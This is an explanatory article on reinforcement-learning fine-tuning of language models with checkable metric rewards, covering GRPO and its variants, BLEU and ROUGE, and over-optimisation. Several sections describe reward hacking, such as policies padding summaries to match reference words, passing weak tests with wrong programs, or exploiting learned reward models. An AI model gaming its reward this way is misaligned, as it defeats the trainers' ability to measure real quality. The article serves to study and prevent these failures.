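# Verifiable metric rewards in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models, and how they are over-optimised

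## What a metric reward is and where the practice comes from

A metric reward is a number that a program computes from checkable features of a text and that a trainer uses to improve a language model. The program might count the words that the text shares with a reference, test whether the text keeps to a length limit, or compare its final answer with an answer key. During training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, the program scores each one, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Developers apply this procedure to a model that has already learned to predict text from a large body of writing. The procedure now underpins most open reasoning models, as Gupta and Joshi note in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies. However, the score stands in for something the trainer cares about more, such as a faithful summary, and training can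 raise the score without improving what it stands for.

### How a model answers, and what fine-tuning changes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token, appends it and runs the model again, until an end marker or a length limit stops the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

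$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ the model's weights, which training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to text by treating the prompt and the tokens so far as the state, and the next token as the action. The policy is then the language model, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy during training.

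Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which changes the probabilities of its possible outputs. Suppose the prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of a news item reporting that a town council has voted to close the Mill Road bridge for repairs from March to June. An untuned model spreads its probability over good summaries, summaries with the wrong month, and perhaps some that invent a quotation from the mayor. Fine-tuning moves probability from some of these summaries to others.

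Supervised fine-tuning does this with example answers. An editor writes a reference summary, "Council closes Mill Road bridge for repairs from March to June", and training raises the probability of each of its tokens given the ones before. It minimises $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t})$, where $y^*$ is the reference. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this loss does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. It counts "shuts" in place of "closes" as a missed token, just as it does "July" in place of "June", although only the wrong month misinforms the reader.

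Another problem is that supervised training only has the model continue correct text. In use, the model continues its own output, so an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything it was trained on. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning the policy practises on its own answers. When a rollout is complete, it receives a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and training tries to raise the average reward over the answers that the policy would write:

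$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

A word count has no gradient, but reinforcement learning can still optimise it. Ranzato and colleagues used REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that needs only the reward's value for each sampled answer, so it works with any program that returns a number. It makes the token choices in well-rewarded answers more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now the common choice, also needs only reward values, and it compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts for the same prompt.

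Unlike training on example answers, training on a metric reward can reinforce only what the policy itself writes. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Giving partial credit for near misses can help, as can supervised training beforehand. Ranzato and colleagues used supervised training first because a policy that starts at random, with some ten thousand words to choose from at each of ten to thirty positions, will practically never produce a good sentence. The same limit applies to undesirable behaviour, since a shortcut has to appear in some rollout before training can strengthen it.

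### The score and what it stands for

The proxy reward is the score the policy trains on. The true reward is the quality the trainer wants. Since that usually can't be computed, the term also refers to the best available measure of it not used in training, such as ratings by human readers.

The bridge story shows how the two can separate. Let the proxy reward be the share of the reference summary's eleven words that a rollout contains, and take two rollouts:

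| Rollout | Words shared | Proxy reward | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Mill Road bridge will shut for repairs between March and June | 7 of 11 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Council closes Mill Road bridge for repairs from March to July | 10 of 11 | 0.91 | No |

If the policy writes each of these summaries half the time, its average proxy reward is 0.77. Training can raise that to 0.91 by making the policy always write the second. If the true reward is 1 for an accurate summary and 0 for an inaccurate one, the average true reward then falls from 0.5 to 0. This happens even though the scoring program counts the words correctly. Most overlap metrics in use also count runs of consecutive words, which would widen the gap between the two summaries' scores, because the wrong summary copies ten words of the reference in order.

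According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, and machine-learning researchers borrowed it.

Reward hacking, or gaming the reward, means earning the proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal. For example, a policy hacks an overlap reward if it fills its summary with every noun in the article to collect matching words. Over-optimisation means continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward stop raising the true reward. This can happen through a slow drift in style, without any identifiable trick.

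Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An overfitted model scores well on its training examples but badly on fresh ones, by the same measure. An over-optimised model does get better at earning the proxy reward, but that reward is a flawed measure of the intended goal. Testing on fresh prompts therefore exposes overfitting but can miss over-optimisation unless the test also uses a different measure.

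### Kinds of metric reward

Overlap rewards compare the answer with a reference text. BLEU, from machine translation, measures roughly what share of the output's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in the reference, and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, from summarisation, measures how much of the reference appears in the output; its variant ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words.

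Format and constraint rewards need no reference text. For the news summary, a program could check that the output is one sentence of under twenty words and contains the name "Mill Road", though a short invented sentence about Mill Road would also pass.

Answer-match rewards suit prompts with one right answer. A request to summarise an item has no single right answer, but a question about the same item, such as "In which month does the closure end?", does. The checker, the program that assigns the reward, extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one, "June". The policy usually has to put its answer in an agreed place so that the checker can find it. Rule-based rewards therefore often add a format term to a correctness term, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes.

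When the answer is a program, the checker can run it. For example, if the task is to write code that extracts the dates from council notices, the checker can run the code on some notices and compare its output with the known dates.

A reward model, by contrast, is a neural network that learns from human preferences to score answers. It can score qualities that nobody knows how to program a check for, such as helpfulness. The line between the terms is not quite settled. Many papers call the checker a verifier, and Gupta and Joshi also use that word for language models that judge an answer against a reference.

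### What "verifiable" promises

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on scores from a checking program instead of a learned reward model, which can have unknown blind spots. "Verifiable" means that the program can compute the score exactly, so the same answer always gets the same score. The term is easily misread as also meaning that the score measures the right thing.

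Advocates of verifiable rewards acknowledge that the check must match the goal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, calls these rewards hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the advantage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is that it has no reward-model error, and that the only remaining failure is an answer that passes the check without being correct.

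Tests can pass many wrong programs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, had two Qwen3 models write programs for standard coding problems and ran each problem's public tests. Of the programs that passed, about 20% were wrong on the CodeContests benchmark, about 25% on LiveCodeBench, and about 65% on TACO. None of the programs that failed was correct, since the tests check conditions that every correct program must meet. The paper calls this pattern one-sided verifiability, because failing a test proves that a program is wrong but passing doesn't prove that it is correct. Public tests are a weak checker, and a fuller suite would pass fewer wrong programs. But the models had not yet trained against the tests, so they had had no chance to learn which wrong programs pass.

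Checkers also reject some correct answers. Gupta and Joshi point out that "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a checker that compares strings may reject one of them. A deterministic checker will repeat this error every time, so determinism does not guarantee that a checker applies its own criterion correctly.

Apart from such errors, the trainer must still decide what to reward and by how much. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that deterministic checking makes outcomes simpler to judge but does not settle that choice. Suppose a policy reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. Rewarding it is a success if the trainer wants right numbers, but a false positive (a bad answer that the checker rewards) if the trainer wants sound reasoning. Whether a score is valid depends on its purpose, and computing it more precisely does not make it more valid. A program can score both arithmetic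 and the news summary exactly, but the proxy nearly matches the goal for arithmetic and is far from it for the summary.

### From BLEU to RLVR

Metric rewards are older than the name RLVR by almost a decade. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues, then at Facebook AI Research, trained text generators on BLEU and ROUGE-2 for translation, summarisation and image captioning. They argued that generators should be trained on the metrics researchers used to judge them. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016), Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues at IBM trained directly on the captioning metric CIDEr and raised the best CIDEr score on a standard benchmark from 104.9 to 114.7. Because CIDEr was both the reward and the benchmark metric, we can't tell from the gain whether people would have found the captions better.

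*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a system that first learned from example translations and then trained on a sentence-level variant of BLEU. For English to French, the second stage raised the BLEU score of an eight-model ensemble from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters, on a scale from 0 to 6, gave the translations 4.46 before this stage and 4.44 after it. Google's translation team suggested that the sample of 500 sentences may have been too small, that the BLEU gain may have been too small for raters to notice, or that BLEU might not match quality as people perceive it. The drop of 0.02 is negligible, so it isn't evidence of harm. But the ratings left the team unsure whether reinforcement learning had improved the translations or only the metric, and it stopped using the method in its experiments on production data.

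Other groups had worse results. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) reports that overlap rewards led models to write non-fluent text that scored well. Researchers responded by mixing in the supervised loss, adding hand-made rewards, or switching to metrics that compare meaning. A 2017 experiment with ROUGE had already found that a higher score does not reliably mean a better summary.

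Reward models offered an alternative to metrics such as ROUGE. At OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a network to predict which summary people would prefer, and used its output as the reward. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. In the same study, ROUGE became less reliable as the summaries improved. Its rankings matched the human labellers' preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from supervised models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs from the model trained on human feedback. The reward model also became unreliable when a model was trained too hard against it, and its scores eventually ran opposite to human preferences.

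Research on metrics and research on reward models then developed separately. Gehrmann found that fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other, and he argues that the separation led to repeated mistakes.

*Tulu 3* (November 2024) introduced the name RLVR as part of an open recipe for training language models after their initial training. The recipe kept the usual objective of training on human feedback but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints. The paper presents the method as a simplification of earlier work. It also reports over-optimisation. When the developers let the policy move further from its starting point, its average score across a range of evaluations typically fell.

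Wide adoption followed *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The paper's first model, R1-Zero, was trained with GRPO on two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct result and the other for placing the reasoning between designated tags. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This gain is better evidence than the 2016 captioning score, because the goal in a competition with numerical answers is to get the right number. Neither reward measured readability, and R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

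DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. It still used them for helpfulness and safety, which no program could check. In the final training stage, it limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking. Overlap rewards have since returned for such open-ended tasks. Chang and colleagues trained directly on BLEU in 2025, in a method named BLEUBERI, and *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) builds checkable content and style rewards from reference answers.

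## How GRPO turns scores into weight updates

GRPO samples a group of rollouts for each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. DeepSeek introduced the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions. Scores are compared only within a group, so their absolute level has no effect on the update. In the original version, the overall size of the gaps between scores has no effect either, so the tiny gaps that a metric such as ROUGE can produce change the weights as much as large ones would.

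### One training step

For each prompt $x$ in a batch, the current policy generates a group of $G$ rollouts, $y_1,\dots,y_G$. DeepSeek used 64 per question, and many later runs use 8 or 16. The checker gives each rollout a reward $r_i$, or several rewards that the trainer adds up.

The trainer then turns rewards into advantages. An advantage states how much better a rollout scored than its group, and it sets the direction and strength of the update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* writes it as

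$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's mean reward, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the best-scoring summary of the Mill Road bridge story is the one that wrongly gives July as the end of the closure, training raises the probability of "July" along with that of the correct words around it. Gupta and Joshi note more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

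Generating rollouts is slow, so a trainer may make several weight updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the rollouts. GRPO tracks the change with a probability ratio for each token:

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

The ratio's denominator is the probability the token had when the policy generated it. The ratio starts at 1 and moves away from 1 as the weights change.

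Clipping limits how much one batch can change a token's probability. With a clip range $c$ of 0.2, if a token had probability 0.30 in an above-average rollout, raising that probability increases the objective only up to 0.36. In a below-average rollout, lowering it increases the objective only down to 0.24. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, clipping does not apply, so the update can still correct it. The limit applies to each batch of rollouts separately, so the policy can still change a lot over hundreds of batches.

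The KL penalty concerns that longer journey. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek estimated it at each sampled token with

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

where both probabilities are for the token $y_{i,t}$ given the text before it. The expression is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. For example, it is about 0.19 if the policy gives a token probability 0.50 and the reference gives it 0.25.

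The full objective puts these pieces together:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

The expectation runs over prompts and sampled groups, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. An optimiser computes the gradient of this objective and moves the weights a small step to increase it. The updated policy then generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

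When the trainer makes only one update per batch, as DeepSeek did for its 2024 model, the ratio is still 1 and clipping does nothing. Clipping matters when the trainer reuses rollouts, as Hou (2026) found in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*. Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and made 32 updates from each batch. The runs with clipping ended at 52% to 54% accuracy, about the same as a run that always used fresh rollouts, while the runs without it ended at 46% to 49%.

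### What GRPO keeps from REINFORCE and PPO

REINFORCE estimates the gradient of the average reward from samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The number $b$ is a baseline. Overlap scores are never negative, so without a baseline the update tries to raise the probability of nearly every sampled answer, with a stronger push for the good ones. The resulting gradient is correct on average but very noisy. Subtracting a baseline removes much of the noise. It leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the answer, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1 and the baseline's contribution therefore averages to zero.

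Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm that became standard for training on human preferences, learns its baseline using a second network. This value network predicts from each partial answer how much reward the finished answer will earn. According to *DeepSeekMath*, it takes a lot of memory and computation because it is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the network has to make a prediction at every token. GRPO therefore drops the value network and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. According to Lambert, this cuts the number of model copies in memory from three to two, although GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt.

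GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping. PPO implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token, but GRPO puts it in the loss. The penalty therefore doesn't affect the advantages, and it can still change the weights when all the advantages are zero.

One might object that the group mean is not a legitimate baseline, since it includes the reward of the very rollout it is judging. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show why this is harmless. If $b_i$ is the mean of the other rollouts' rewards, then

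$$r_i-\mu=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i)$$

so including the rollout's own reward only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. Comparing each rollout with the mean of the others is an established method in its own right, named REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). On the first update from a batch, then, GRPO without its KL term amounts to REINFORCE with a sensible baseline, plus two rescalings: the division by $\sigma$ and the division by $T_i$.

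### Small differences push as hard as large ones

Suppose the policy writes four summaries and an overlap metric scores them 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The mean is 0.3. The squared deviations are 0.01, 0, 0 and 0.01, which average 0.005, so the standard deviation is about 0.071. Dividing each score's deviation from the mean by 0.071 gives the advantages in the first row below, where $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore.

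| Rewards | Reward minus mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | −0.1, 0, 0, +0.1 | 0.071 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 0.300, 0.301, 0.301, 0.302 | −0.001, 0, 0, +0.001 | 0.00071 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The gaps in the second group are a hundred times smaller, and the advantages are the same. A difference of 0.001 in an overlap score might come from one extra "the", yet it pushes the policy as hard as a difference that a reader would notice. The constant $\varepsilon$ softens this only slightly: at 0.0001, the second group's advantages shrink to ±1.24. (Code that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gives ±1.22 in place of ±1.41, with the same effect.)

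Hou states that replacing every reward $r$ with $ar+b$, where $a$ is positive, leaves the advantages unchanged. This is convenient for right-or-wrong rewards, because scoring a correct answer 10 and a wrong one 0 gives the same advantages as scoring them 1 and −1.

Right-or-wrong rewards also limit how much the division can magnify a difference. In a group of eight, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, when one rollout differs from the other seven, and the largest is 0.5, when the group splits evenly. Dividing by $\sigma$ therefore multiplies the deviations by between 2 and 3. A finely graded metric can have a much smaller standard deviation. In the table's second row, the division multiplies the deviations by about 1,400. Differences caused by formatting accidents or rounding can therefore produce a full-strength training signal.

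### Groups with equal rewards

If all the rollouts in a group get the same score, whether high or low, none deviates from the group mean, so every advantage is zero. The group then contributes to the gradient only through the KL term.

Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common when rewards are right-or-wrong. A policy that solves a problem with probability $p$ produces such a group of $G$ answers with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, which is about 66% at $p=0.05$ and $G=8$. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no gradient.

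A poor prompt can leave nearly every group without a training signal. Hou's model, given instructions but no worked examples, answered 0.08% of the questions correctly, so 99.4% of its groups would have contained only wrong answers. By Hou's estimate, a 200-step run would have produced about 40 useful groups out of 6,400. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 18.3% before any training, and about 80% of groups then provided a signal.

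Larger groups help too, especially on hard problems. Bay and Yearick calculate that the average update needs 11 rollouts to reach 95% of its large-group strength on a problem the policy solves half the time, and 69 on one it solves 5% of the time. A fixed group size of eight therefore works well for problems of medium difficulty but poorly for hard ones.

### What Dr. GRPO and DAPO change

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that each rescaling biases training. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", removes both.

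Dividing by $T_i$ introduces a length bias. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each token of the short answer gets a push of −0.01 and each token of the long one gets −0.001. Training therefore favours long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the correct ones. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum answer length.

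Liu and colleagues compared the two versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on competition mathematics. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, the growth stopped, and wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter, at similar accuracy. The experiment suggests that the loss formula caused some of the lengthening in R1-Zero and its imitators, which many people had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. They also found the same bias in five open-source implementations of PPO, which divide by length even though PPO's published formula does not.

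Dividing by $\sigma$ introduces what Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never answers correctly. *What Broke & Why* describes these questions as getting larger advantages than evenly split ones. For right-or-wrong rewards this is misleading. Bay and Yearick prove that the GRPO update for one prompt equals

$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_{+}-\bar{s}_{-})$$

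where $\bar{s}_{+}$ is the average gradient of log-probability over the correct rollouts and $\bar{s}_{-}$ the average over the wrong ones. Without the division, the factor becomes $\sigma^2$. An even split gives the largest factor in both cases. In a group of eight with a single correct answer, the factor is 66% of that maximum under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. So GRPO does favour extreme questions, but only by comparison with Dr. GRPO.

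Whether that is a fault depends on the goal. Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of plain average accuracy. GRPO gives more weight to rare successes, and in Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts it improved the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The simulation used a single adjustable number per prompt instead of a language model, so it illustrates the formula more than it predicts real training. The case against dividing by the standard deviation is stronger for graded metrics. Without the division, the first two groups in the table get advantages of ±0.1 and ±0.001, so the trivial difference in scores is not magnified. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable.

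DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) keeps GRPO's division by $\sigma$ but changes other parts of the algorithm. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, first describes a failed attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results. Plain GRPO brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 30% on the 2024 AIME competition, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model. Early in training, the policy's answers had become nearly identical, which left it little to learn from.

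One cause was the upper clip limit, which restricts increases for unlikely tokens but not for very likely ones. With a range of 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 on one batch, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. DAPO raises the upper range to 0.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.2.

Its second change, dynamic sampling, discards every group whose rewards are equal because its answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that this requires generating more answers, but the ByteDance team still reached the same accuracy sooner with it, partly because a few very long answers take up most of the generation time.

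DAPO also averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, so a token in a long answer counts as much as one in a short answer. It leaves answers that hit the length limit out of the loss, adds a gradual penalty for approaching that limit, and drops the KL term. The team added the changes one at a time, and accuracy rose from 30% to 36% after leaving out cut-off answers, 38% with the higher clip limit, 41% with the length penalty, 42% with averaging over tokens, and 50% with dynamic sampling. Each gain depends on the order of the changes, so the last eight points are not a clean measure of dynamic sampling's effect. Gupta and Joshi report that leaving out cut-off answers helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long.

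### Practice in 2026

GRPO now refers to several formulas. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation page for its widely used training library TRL, lists several versions of the loss. By default, TRL leaves out the KL term, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. Mintlify's *grpo trainer*, a list of the library's parameters, gives DAPO's loss and a group size of eight as the defaults.

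Published recipes combine these options in different ways. *Sample What You Say* (2026) makes both of Dr. GRPO's changes but keeps a KL penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) keeps both rescalings and drops the penalty.

| Recipe | Divides by standard deviation | Divides loss by | KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | Yes | Each answer's length | 0.04 |
| Dr. GRPO, from Liu and colleagues | No | A constant | 0 |
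| *DAPO* | Yes | All tokens in the group | 0 |
| Hugging Face default | Yes | All tokens | 0 |
| *Sample What You Say* | No | A constant | 0.02 |
| *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* | Yes | Each answer's length | 0 |

Settings within a recipe also vary widely. For DeepSeek-R1, Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists a KL weight of 0.001 and a clip range of 10, which lets a token's probability rise elevenfold on one batch and removes the lower limit. The same index describes a compromise on the standard deviation, which is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If the first two groups in the earlier table made up a batch, their advantages would be about ±2 and ±0.02, so the trivial difference would stay small.

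Most of these recipes drop the KL term, for different reasons. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker makes this unnecessary. The DAPO team wanted the policy to move far from its starting point. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which also uses DAPO's asymmetric clipping and skips the division by $\sigma$, dropped the penalty because the reference model did not fit in the memory of two GPUs. Liu and colleagues' argument holds only if the checker matches the trainer's goal for anything the policy might write. A numerical answer key nearly meets this condition, but an overlap metric clearly does not.

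DAPO's gains show that changes to GRPO can matter a great deal on a right-or-wrong reward, but the choice of normalisation and baseline made little difference in Hou's runs. Hou compared four variants that differed only in those choices, over 80 steps with two random seeds each, and their average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%. Only Dr. GRPO beat the standard version on both seeds, by 0.3 and 1.8 points, about as much as two seeds of the same variant differ. The prompt made a far bigger difference. Hou tested only one small model with a right-or-wrong reward, so the results don't show how the variants compare on a graded metric, where dividing by $\sigma$ can do the most damage.

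### The 20-character summaries

An undated blog post, *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, describes what happens when all the groups in a run end up with equal rewards. Its author wanted a model to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters and took the code from an older edition of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page, adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the group size was eight, and the reward was

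$$r=-\,|20-\text{length}|$$

with length in characters. The best possible reward is therefore 0. The reward contains nothing about the content of the post, so any 20 characters would earn it.

The policy did not even find that solution. Before it had seen 1% of the dataset, it was answering every prompt with random numbers until it reached the 256-token limit. All eight rollouts in each group had the same length and the same reward, so the advantages were zero and only the KL term still produced a gradient. The KL divergence, which had risen sharply during the collapse, fell to about 0.05 and stayed there, while the reward remained flat for the rest of the run.

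This is better described as a training collapse than as reward hacking, the author's term. A policy that hacks a reward scores well on it, but here the proxy reward did not rise once the outputs had become uniform. The author puts their length at 256 characters, which means a reward of −236, while a plain summary of 100 characters would have earned −80. The policy settled on bad outputs, and their uniformity removed the signal that could have led it away from them.

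The policy may have hacked the reward slightly during training. The reward counted characters, but the length limit counted tokens. If each digit is one token, 256 tokens of digits contain far fewer characters than 256 tokens of English, so switching to digits could have raised the reward for a policy whose outputs already reached the limit. The post does not establish whether this happened.

The low KL divergence at the end is also misleading, since the outputs were still nonsense. It was probably low because GRPO measures the divergence token by token, given the text so far. After a long string of digits, the original model also predicts more digits, so the two models make similar predictions for most of the tokens, even though the original would hardly ever have begun such an answer.

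The training loss would not have revealed the problem either. With one update per batch and the original loss, the advantages in each group cancel out, so the reported loss is just the KL penalty, even in a healthy run. An answer in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* demonstrates this for a user whose model was learning. The loss was almost exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence, but its gradient was not zero. In the collapsed run, the reward part of the gradient had vanished too, and the sign of this was that the spread of rewards within each group had fallen to zero. DAPO's dynamic sampling could not have restored the reward gradient, because there were no mixed groups left to sample.

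## Rewarding overlap with a reference text

Overlap rewards take very little compute, and they work for open-ended prompts that have no single right answer. They need only a reference, which a person or another model can write. But as with the Mill Road bridge summaries, a false answer can share more words with the reference than a true one. Two studies from 2025 trained modern language models on overlap rewards and reached opposite conclusions. Most of the disagreement probably comes from how good the references were compared with what each model could already write.

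### How the metrics work

BLEU and several versions of ROUGE count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced BLEU for evaluating machine translation. For each $n$ from 1 to 4 it uses a precision $p_n$, the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it, so "the the the" earns one match, not three, from a reference with a single "the". The score is

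$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the number of words in the answer and $r$ the number in the reference. BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, an answer could reach perfect precision by copying one short phrase and stopping, which is why Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, likens the penalty to a "cheating detector".

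Papineni also reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with human judgements of translations from four languages. These figures are weaker evidence for BLEU as a reward than they might seem, because BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, where chance differences in wording average out. GRPO uses a score for each answer, and a short answer often shares no four-word sequence with its reference, which makes $p_4$ and the whole score 0.

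In 2004 Lin, in *ROUGE*, defined a family of metrics for summaries. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that the answer contains. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of $m$ words and an answer of $n$ words,

$$R=\frac{\text{LCS}}{m},\qquad P=\frac{\text{LCS}}{n},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

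$R$ is recall, $P$ is precision, and $F_1$ is high only when both are. Lin allowed recall to have more weight than precision, and the summarisation contests of the time weighted it so heavily that precision no longer affected the score. This did little harm because every summary had roughly the same set length. As a reward, pure recall would encourage a policy to keep writing, so trainers generally use $F_1$, for ROUGE-N as well. *Not All Is Lost* (2026) lists newer weighted and paraphrase-aware versions, so "trained on ROUGE" does not identify the reward unless the version is specified.

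chrF applies the same idea to runs of characters, usually up to six, with extra weight on recall. It gives "flooded" partial credit against "flooding", where BLEU and ROUGE see two unrelated words unless the software reduces words to their stems.

BERTScore compares tokens by meaning. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026), which uses it as a reward, sets out the steps. A neural network turns each token into an embedding, a vector that depends on the token and its context. Each token in the answer then takes its similarity to the closest token in the reference, and the average of these is the precision. Going from the reference to the answer gives the recall:

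$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(h_i,h^*_j),\qquad R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\cos(h_i,h^*_j)$$

Here $h_i$ and $h^*_j$ are the embeddings of tokens in the answer and the reference, and $n$ and $m$ now count tokens.

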